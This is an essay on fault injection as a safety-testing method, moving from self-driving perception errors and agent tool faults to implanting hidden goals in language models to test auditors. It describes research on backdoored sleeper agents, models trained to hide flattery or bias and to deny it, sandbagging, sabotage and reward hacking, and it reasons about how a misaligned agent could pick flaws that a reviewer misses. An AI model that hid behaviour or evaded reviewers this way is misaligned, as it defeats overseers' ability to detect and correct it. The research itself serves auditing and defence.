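A tester who doesn't know why a car's braking detector misses people can still imitate a miss. Whenever the detector sends the command to brake, the tester blocks the command and checks whether anything else stops the car. The test is the same whether real misses come from a lack of bicycles in the training scenes, a flipped bit or a cause nobody has thought of.

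This approach requires a list of the component's possible errors, but not knowledge of their causes. The list is short for the braking detector, which can fail to brake, brake unnecessarily, or brake at the wrong time. A wrong command counts as a fault in the car as a whole, so injecting one is ordinary fault injection.

The result is also a real coverage figure. Suppose the tester blocks the command 1,000 times with a person ahead, and a separate radar system stops the car 970 times. Coverage is then 0.97, which measures the radar's protection. Retraining the detector wouldn't change this figure, but a better detector would score higher on 1,000 pictures of people with bicycles.

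### Guards around a component that nobody understands

Injecting wrong outputs is most useful when safety depends on the parts of the system around the learned component, as *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues it should. Testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that critical systems need, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a trained network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby want to place as little trust as possible in the learned component and have simpler components, called guards, check its behaviour while it runs.

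They give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a certain block of airspace. AI can fly the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it leaves that airspace. These two systems need no AI because they don't have to recognise anything.

Guarding a car is harder because a guard that checks planned manoeuvres needs data on where people are, and this often comes from the same learned perception software that the rest of the car uses. If that software misses a pedestrian, the guard will allow a manoeuvre that hits them. A guard with its own perception usually needs AI too, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they can't give strong assurance for it.

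The alternative is a crude guard, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that engineers can assure such a system for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it is prone to false alarms and does nothing about many other hazards.

They suggest adding a safety system, with its own simpler perception, between the main system and the emergency system. If the main system classified an object as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency system would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and brake hard. The safety system could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. It only has to make emergency braking rare, so it needs weaker evidence than the emergency system does.

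A tester can inject errors into each of these layers, and the choice of layer affects what the test shows. Deleting a pedestrian from the main system's list of objects shows whether a guard with separate perception can help. If the main system and the guard share the list, the deletion hides the pedestrian from both, and only the emergency brake is left.

### Modelling what a car fails to see

To inject realistic errors, testers can use a perception error model. This program takes the true positions of objects in a simulated street and returns what a car's perception software might report:

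perceived world = true world + error.

The errors include missed objects, false objects (often called ghosts), wrong labels and wrong positions. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), a position error of about one metre is typically enough to cause a safety violation, for instance by making another vehicle appear to be in the wrong lane. How large an error must be to be dangerous depends on the situation.

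Early versions used error rates that researchers chose by hand. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, estimated them from data. They ran 1,000 recorded street scenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Each scene lasted 20 seconds, and people had labelled the true positions of objects for every half second of footage. The researchers then matched each object the software reported to a real one within 10 metres.

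They then divided the area around the car into zones by distance and direction, and sorted objects by how much of them was visible. For each combination, they estimated how often the software lost an object it had just detected and how often it found one it had just missed. They also estimated the average and spread of its position errors. Where they had little data, they borrowed from neighbouring zones.

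The team used the resulting models in a driving simulator, with 500 runs for each combination of sensors and traffic situation. In one situation, a pedestrian walked into the road in front of the car. With only a camera, the car came within one metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. With lidar, alone or combined with the other sensors, it never came that close. The camera-based software had detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but reported the wrong position, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem.

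The model can only produce the types of error that its designers included. Piazzoni and colleagues left out false objects, so the perfect result with lidar doesn't show whether the car would brake for something that isn't there. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a more flexible model that learns to imitate a particular detector. This model can add false objects and reproduce errors that depend on the rest of the scene, such as reporting one vehicle twice.

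Gaps in the recordings also carry over to a model fitted to them. If the recordings contain nobody pushing a bicycle, the model will underestimate how often the software misses such people. But because the model lists errors instead of causes, it can still generate a missed pedestrian, and the tester can find out what the car does after a miss even if the estimated frequency is wrong. Piazzoni and colleagues add that proper validation would require physical tests to check that the simulated car behaves like a real one.

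### Ten missed frames in a row

How errors follow one another can matter more than how many there are. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of video frames, and the car brakes in time if it detects the pedestrian in at least one of ten frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is small enough to ignore. But if a single cause, such as glare, spoils all ten frames whenever it occurs, the probability is 1%. The detector's average miss rate is the same in both cases.

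Real errors usually lie in between. Let r be the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian again, given that it missed them in the previous frame. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × r⁹, because the first miss has probability 0.01 and each of the other nine has probability r.

| Probability that a miss continues in the next frame | Probability of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
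| 0.01 (independent misses) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 51,000 |
| 0.9 | About 1 in 260 |
| 1 (one cause spoils all ten frames) | 1 in 100 |

A tester who removes pedestrians from random frames would therefore conclude that the car is extremely safe, even if the miss rate is realistic, so Piazzoni and colleagues modelled how detections change over time.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a long gap of this kind in a simulator. A car turned a corner into low sun, and its detector missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The pedestrian was clearly visible before the turn and visible again afterwards.

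Yang and Wang had added a guard that tracked objects over time, and it raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had vanished. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector violated its safety requirement 31 times without giving a warning. The guard caught 29 of these violations and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In the two it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The list of errors did not include wrong labels, so the guard's rule, which covered low confidence and vanishing pedestrians, did not check for them.

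### Searching for the most dangerous error

Random injection can also miss the moments when an error matters. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) showed this in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* with DriveFI, a tool they tested in simulation on driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu. DriveFI could flip bits in a graphics processor or change the outputs of software modules directly, for example by deleting an obstacle, doubling its distance or setting the throttle to maximum.

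Over several weeks, the team ran about 5,000 random injections and found no safety hazards. The driving systems combined several sensors, tracked objects over time and received new data several times a second, so they usually recovered from a brief error. Some hazards appeared when the team corrupted the same output for many consecutive frames, as expected from the calculation above.

The team then looked for single errors that could cause a crash. They could inject 41 types of error at any of 2,400 moments in each driving scenario, which makes 98,400 possible injections. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would have taken 615 days.

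DriveFI narrowed the search with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each part of the driving system affects the others. For each possible error, the network predicted how the car would be moving a moment later. DriveFI then calculated the safety margin,

margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − stopping distance,

and kept the errors that would change it from positive to zero or negative. In one example, another vehicle had just changed lanes in front of the car, which reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment caused an accident.

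Across three scenarios with Baidu's system, the search took less than four hours and identified 561 errors as dangerous. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them, or 82%, caused hazards. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 moments. In one scenario, those moments included when the system first registered a pedestrian and when it began to brake.

The random injections suggest that coverage is close to 100%, while the targeted ones give 18%. Neither figure is the probability that the car will handle an error in use, because the random injections were made without regard to how often each error occurs, and DriveFI selected the errors most likely to cause harm. The search is better suited to finding weaknesses than to estimating a failure rate. Later work, such as *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), applies the idea specifically to perception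 errors.

### Wrong results for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model calls tools, such as a program that searches files or books a flight. Testers can replace a tool's result with a wrong one and see what the agent does. In this test, the learned component has to protect against the error instead of causing it.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials in which six models carried out 24 multi-step tasks. Each trial contained at most one fault, in which a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected the name of an input, or returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Another language model then judged whether the tested model had treated the result as a problem.

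| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong result | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row matters because agents sometimes report problems that don't exist, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to be right. An instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, although Kraishan tried it with only one pair of models. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering noticed fewer problems than the ordinary versions. The models were not the strongest available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

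Kraishan also compared the final state of each task with that of a run without faults. This comparison needed a baseline too, because two fault-free runs of the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong result, the final states matched 60.4% of the time, which is hardly lower. But this measure doesn't count cases where an agent leaves every file and booking as it should be and still tells the user a wrong number.

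The same outcome can also have different explanations. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that an agent may or may not receive information that contradicts the injected error. Suppose two agents both report a false bank balance, but one of them saw the correct balance after the error was injected and ignored it. That agent's mistake is more serious, although a simple score would rate both the same.

Testers can choose more realistic tool faults by consulting reports from software developers. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses such reports to support parts of its list of faults, which includes outdated results and tools that report success without doing anything. The reports show that some of these faults occur in use, but not how often. The list also includes models calling tools that don't exist, which is the model's mistake and can't be produced by changing a tool's result.

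### A faulty member of the group

Several agents can also work together, with one writing a program, for example, and another testing it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each group unreliable. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or left the agent unchanged and inserted errors into its messages. By default, they altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message.

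The team tested six systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, using the now outdated models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, 10.5% in flat groups, where all the agents talk to one another, and 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. The team tried to protect two of the more vulnerable systems by letting agents challenge one another and adding an inspector, which recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

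Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found a different ranking. They delayed, deleted or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. About a fifth of the failures with complete records came without an immediate warning, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing.

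In both studies, a second source of information protected the group, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of hierarchies to a senior agent that saw several answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues found that flat groups did better mainly when evidence was passing to the agent that would check it or decide, because that agent could get the evidence another way. Whether a group is called hierarchical or flat is a poor guide to whether it has a second source, so a result for one type of error may not carry over to another.

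Zhou and colleagues exclude errors that come purely from an agent's own reasoning. Huang and colleagues imitate such errors, but they choose how many to insert and ask a language model to write them. Neither experiment shows how often a group of unaltered agents would make the same mistakes.

### When nobody can list the wrong outputs

A car's perception software reports objects, positions and labels, so a tester can list the ways a report can be wrong. A general-purpose language model can produce almost any text. If it chooses each token from 100,000 options, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

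When there are too many wrong outputs to try in full, testers could sample them, as they already do with bit flips. The obstacle is deciding which outputs are wrong, because the same sentence can be right in one conversation and dangerous in another, whereas a flipped bit is an error wherever it occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby say that for a system with a specific purpose, engineers can work out the hazards from that purpose and the system's surroundings. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider everything people might ask it to do and everywhere they might use it.

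*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) says that language models have huge numbers of defects that are individually rare. A tester could inject the thousand most common mistakes and still leave out most of the mistakes a model can make.

The difficulty is smaller when a conventional program can check the answer. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker can reject any invalid step, including kinds of mistake that nobody has listed. For many other tasks, such as giving advice or writing a report, people can't fully specify a correct answer. A program that checks these answers probably needs AI as well, and its own errors are just as hard to list.

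Wrong outputs also depend on the situation. When a tester deletes a pedestrian from the detector's report on a clear day, the guard's camera has a clear view. The detector's real misses are more likely in glare or darkness, when the guard may have trouble too.

Suppose the guard fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but in one out of ten of the situations that defeat the detector. Injecting misses on clear days would measure the guard's coverage as 0.9999, although its coverage of real misses is 0.9. Multiplying the detector's failure rate by the guard's overall failure rate would therefore greatly overstate the protection. Bloomfield and Rushby call such multiplication "simplistic" and say that engineers have no feasible way to confirm that the failures are independent. Testers can reduce the problem by injecting errors under difficult conditions, but they have to know which conditions are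 difficult, so they still have to do part of the search for causes.

The errors of a model with unwanted aims may also depend on the check meant to catch them. Suppose a reviewing program catches 95% of the flaws that a tester inserts at random into code an agent wrote. An agent that wanted to get a flaw past the reviewer would look for one of the other 5%. If it could reliably find one, the reviewer's coverage against that agent would be 0%, despite the measured 95%. A search like DriveFI's tests for this better than random injection does, but it needs a list of possible errors and a way to predict their effects.

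Huang and colleagues came closer to this situation when they instructed an agent to make mistakes that the other agents wouldn't notice. With GPT-3.5, this lowered performance by 11.4%, slightly less than inserting errors into messages did, partly because the agent gradually lost track of its instructions. With GPT-4o, it lowered performance by 18.2%, compared with 11.3% for inserted errors. The more capable model was apparently better at making harmful mistakes, although the comparison isn't entirely even, because GPT-3.5 wrote the inserted errors in both cases. Because the researchers gave the agent its aim, the experiment can't show which errors a model would make when pursuing an aim it had acquired in training.

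## Can unwanted goals be implanted in a model as test faults?

Researchers can train an unwanted behaviour or goal into a model on purpose and then check whether auditors find it. This is the nearest counterpart to fault injection for failures such as reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation, where an undamaged model pursues the wrong goal. The tester knows what the flaw is and can score the audit against it. But the score indicates how well auditors would find accidental flaws only if those are about as easy to find as planted ones.

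### Seeding bugs in a program

Programmers in the 1970s had the same difficulty. Gerald Weinberg suggested in 1970 secretly adding random errors to a program to see how many the programmer would find. The idea came from an air-defence system that put artificial aircraft on radar screens, which kept the operators alert and showed how many aircraft they noticed. Harlan Mills of IBM then used seeded bugs to estimate how many natural ones remained.

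Suppose a tester adds 50 bugs to a program, and colleagues find 40 of them along with 80 natural bugs. They found 40/50 = 80% of the seeded bugs. If they also found 80% of the natural ones, the program originally had

80 / 0.8 = 100

natural bugs, and 20 remain. A sample of 50 leaves some uncertainty. The 95% interval for the share found is about 0.69 to 0.91, which puts the total between 88 and 116.

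The assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find can cause a much larger error. If natural bugs are half as easy to find, the colleagues found only 40% of them, so there were 200 and 120 remain. The test results would be the same. Weinberg admitted that people can't imitate real bugs as well as they can imitate aircraft on a radar screen.

### How researchers implant a flaw

AI researchers call a model with an implanted flaw a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. They build such models because the right answer is usually unknown when they evaluate naturally occurring misalignment, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains.

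In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known early example, Hubinger and colleagues implanted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and found that these could persist through safety training. According to *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), Hubinger's team measured the behaviour both with and without the trigger, which shows whether a model has learned the backdoor or behaves badly all the time. The experiment tested safety training as a safeguard, much as the Delta-4 campaign tested the network's protective mechanisms.

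Later work tests auditors instead. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) implanted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One version flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, both using fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that testers had observed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. When they told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

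Many of the models readily revealed their implanted behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The team therefore trained them not to reveal it, using a weaker and a stronger method. They combined each of the two ways of implanting a behaviour with each of these methods, which produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

The researchers also have to confirm that the flaw is present. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios meant to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. The current sensors in the Delta-4 campaign had a similar purpose.

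### From human teams to automated auditors

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game in which four human teams tried to find the objective without being told what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams succeeded.

Such games are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Researchers have therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. One of the agents in Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 35% to 93%.

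AuditBench provides a larger sample. Its auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the audited model and use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judges whether any is right. The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
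| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, a program that tests models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal calculation meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

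In the three best tools, a second model prepared a varied set of inputs. When the agent had to prepare the inputs itself, the same techniques helped no more than chat alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

A tool can also distract the auditor. Agents with Petri's results questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But they found another, withholding information that might be used to harm animals, in only 37 runs instead of 60. Attempts to make the models more honest often led them to report misbehaviour they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

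Tools that examine the inside of a model had mixed results. In one version of a model with a bias against laws regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, raised this to 8. But two of the tools that only supply inputs and read outputs raised it to 15.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours and trained a small add-on that makes each model describe what it has learned. An agent with this add-on succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for theirs, so the add-on's lead may be small.

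Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that such an add-on quickly memorises the models it trains on. Training it on blends of those models raised the rate of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. This figure measures the add-on alone, and the Petri results show that useful evidence doesn't always help an agent reach the right conclusion.

### Can auditors recognise a sound model?

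Every model in AuditBench has an implanted flaw, so an auditor is not penalized for suspecting all of them or for making ten guesses. In practice, an auditor who flags every model is useless, so some auditing games include models without the flaw.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which auditors tried to identify models that sandbagged, or concealed an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were benign but could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, that might mislead the auditors. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and 50% or less for each benign model, and provide clear evidence for their accusations.

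In the first phase, they classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they could train the models on a few correct answers and see whether performance rose sharply. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

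Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, a result that random guessing would produce one time in 32.

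The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs' averages less distinctive. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

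These two games suggest that auditors' success depends heavily on whether a model hides its flaw and how closely the benign models resemble the flawed ones. They don't provide a reliable success rate, because each involved only five models and one set of auditors.

### Finding a behaviour without finding the goal

Most implanted flaws are behaviours, such as flattery, that a model can learn without having a broader goal. The model from Marks and colleagues comes closer to having one, because its many odd habits all serve to raise its score from a reward model.

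Shenoy and colleagues tested their add-on on a copy of this model with 52 known behaviours. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of them, compared with 2 without the add-on. One of the 16 was a behaviour the model had not learned directly but had generalised from the others. However, the model never said that it was trying to raise its score. This may be partly because the add-on was trained on models with a single behaviour to report.

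This audit resembles bug seeding more closely than most do, because a single model contains many known flaws. The auditors found 16 of the 52, or about 31%. But counting behaviours like bugs could be misleading, because an auditor who found all 52 might still not recognise the objective behind them, and so fail to predict a 53rd.

### Does the way of implanting a flaw affect detection?

In AuditBench, the auditor's success rate varied with how the models had been trained. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalise how strongly the versions showed their behaviour, so some may have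 been easier to audit because they misbehaved more.

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also leave traces that make the flaw unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 fine-tuned models with that of their originals on ordinary web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference corresponded to words such as "culinary". An agent given this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

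Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied the method of implanting a behaviour separately from the behaviour's strength. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They implanted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into one of the original stages of the model's training instead of adding it afterwards. They also trained other models, called students, on the answers of models that already had the quirk.

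They then used an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. The second column of the table shows how often this method identified the quirk. The third shows the result of the bug-seeding formula for an imaginary auditor who has used the same tool on many models and found 10 natural flaws.

| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified | Estimated number of natural flaws |
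|---|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% | 24 |
| Training as part of an original stage | 10.8% | 93 |
| Learning from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% | 35 |
| Learning from a model trained on documents | 21.7% | 46 |
| Learning from a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% | 179 |

The auditor's estimate could be 24 or 179, depending on which implanted models they used for calibration. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student is harder to interpret because it learns the quirk from another model's ordinary answers rather than from the unnatural material researchers often use for fine-tuning. They found less variation when they changed only the order of the training data, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance.

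The obvious remedy for narrow training is to mix in unrelated material. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that this removes most of the traces. But in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing in unrelated material made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Their models had only about a billion parameters, and the results may differ for larger models and more serious flaws.

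Implanting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make the flaw harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Some models had learned to answer with a single word, so they gave no reason when an auditor asked them to explain a decision. Their reasoning on unrelated mathematics problems had also become easy to distinguish from the original model's.

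Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. When this restored more of a model's general ability, one of the nine interpretability tools they tested also became better at recovering the hidden rule. They therefore recommend checking that a model with an implanted flaw still talks, reasons and answers general questions like the original.

This complicates a common defence of artificial test models. *Pando* argues that if a tool fails on a simple implanted rule, it is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which is harder. The argument works only if implanted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. But a damaged model may be harder to audit than a natural one, and Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may be too, because the team trained them directly to underperform.

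A control model can help show what a tool is detecting. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five flawed models with a control trained on the same questions but with good answers. If a tool flags both, it is probably detecting the fine-tuning rather than the flaw.

### Flaws that nobody implanted

The best test of whether implanted flaws are representative of natural ones would be to compare how often the same auditors find each kind. Nobody can do this directly, because the number of natural flaws is unknown. The Anthropic agent that found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours also noticed unplanned behaviour in the Claude 4 models, including conversations that tended to drift towards spiritual themes. The agent can therefore find some natural flaws, but the share it misses is unknown.

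AuditBench has a related problem, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original Llama's own flaws. An agent might discover one of those and get no credit for it. In bug seeding, by contrast, the data include both the natural bugs and the seeded bugs that testers find.

Some researchers study misbehaviour whose content they know but did not implant. Several Chinese companies train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of obtaining honest answers from two such models. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. The censored models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so the models evidently contained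 at least some of the facts.

One of the most effective techniques was to have the model continue a text outside the chat format, and the best tool in AuditBench was also based on this. Another was fine-tuning the models on honest answers about unrelated subjects. No technique eliminated all false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues asked a censored model whether its own answers were false, it classified them almost as accurately as an uncensored model did.

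The technique's success on both kinds of model is encouraging, but the comparison has limits. The developers deliberately trained the models to censor. The censorship also consists of concealing facts, and an auditor who can extract those facts may still be unable to identify an unwanted goal.

Reward hacking that develops during training is closer to the failures that matter here. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on an agent that looked for it in four training runs. In three of them, the agent compared successive versions of the model and narrowed down when the hacking began. In the fourth, it compared only the first and last versions, which can show that hacking exists but not when it started. The three successes mainly involved conspicuous shortcuts, such as repeated words or templates, and subtler hacking may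 need a different strategy, according to the paper.

Researchers can also create the conditions for a flaw without including examples of it in the training data. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the training examples contain only users who give correct answers and a model that confirms them. From these examples, the model could learn to confirm answers because they are right or because the user gave them. If it later confirms wrong answers, it has acquired its flaw much as the CoinRun agent did, and the researchers know what to look for.

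Natural flaws may also be older than implanted ones. Auditors usually examine a model soon after researchers implant a flaw, and they can often compare it with the earlier version. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours. The model described a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when they added it after training their add-on, but in 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already present before they trained the add-on. Szablewski and colleagues likewise found that most of their tools worked best when they could compare a model with its original. A company auditing a new model may have no earlier version without the flaw.

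### What does the success rate measure?

An audit of implanted flaws measures the auditors and their tools. If Sheshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with a stronger agent, the success rate would probably rise, even though the 56 models would be just as flawed. According to the subtitle of *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor brings out "can be sensitive to the context the auditor is given", such as a realistic codebase to use in its tests.

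To draw a conclusion about a new model, a company also needs to know how often its auditors raise false alarms and how likely the model was to have a flaw in the first place. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious unwanted goal, and auditors detect 60% of such goals but also raise the alarm about 20% of sound models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the goal and the auditors miss 40 of them, while 720 of the 900 sound models pass. The chance that a model has the goal after passing the audit is therefore

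40 / (40 + 720) = 0.053,

or about half of what it was before.

If the auditors detect 60% of implanted goals but only 20% of natural ones, they miss 80 of the 100 flawed models. A model that passes then has a 10% chance of being flawed (80 / (80 + 720) = 0.1), the same as before the audit, despite the 60% detection rate on implanted goals.
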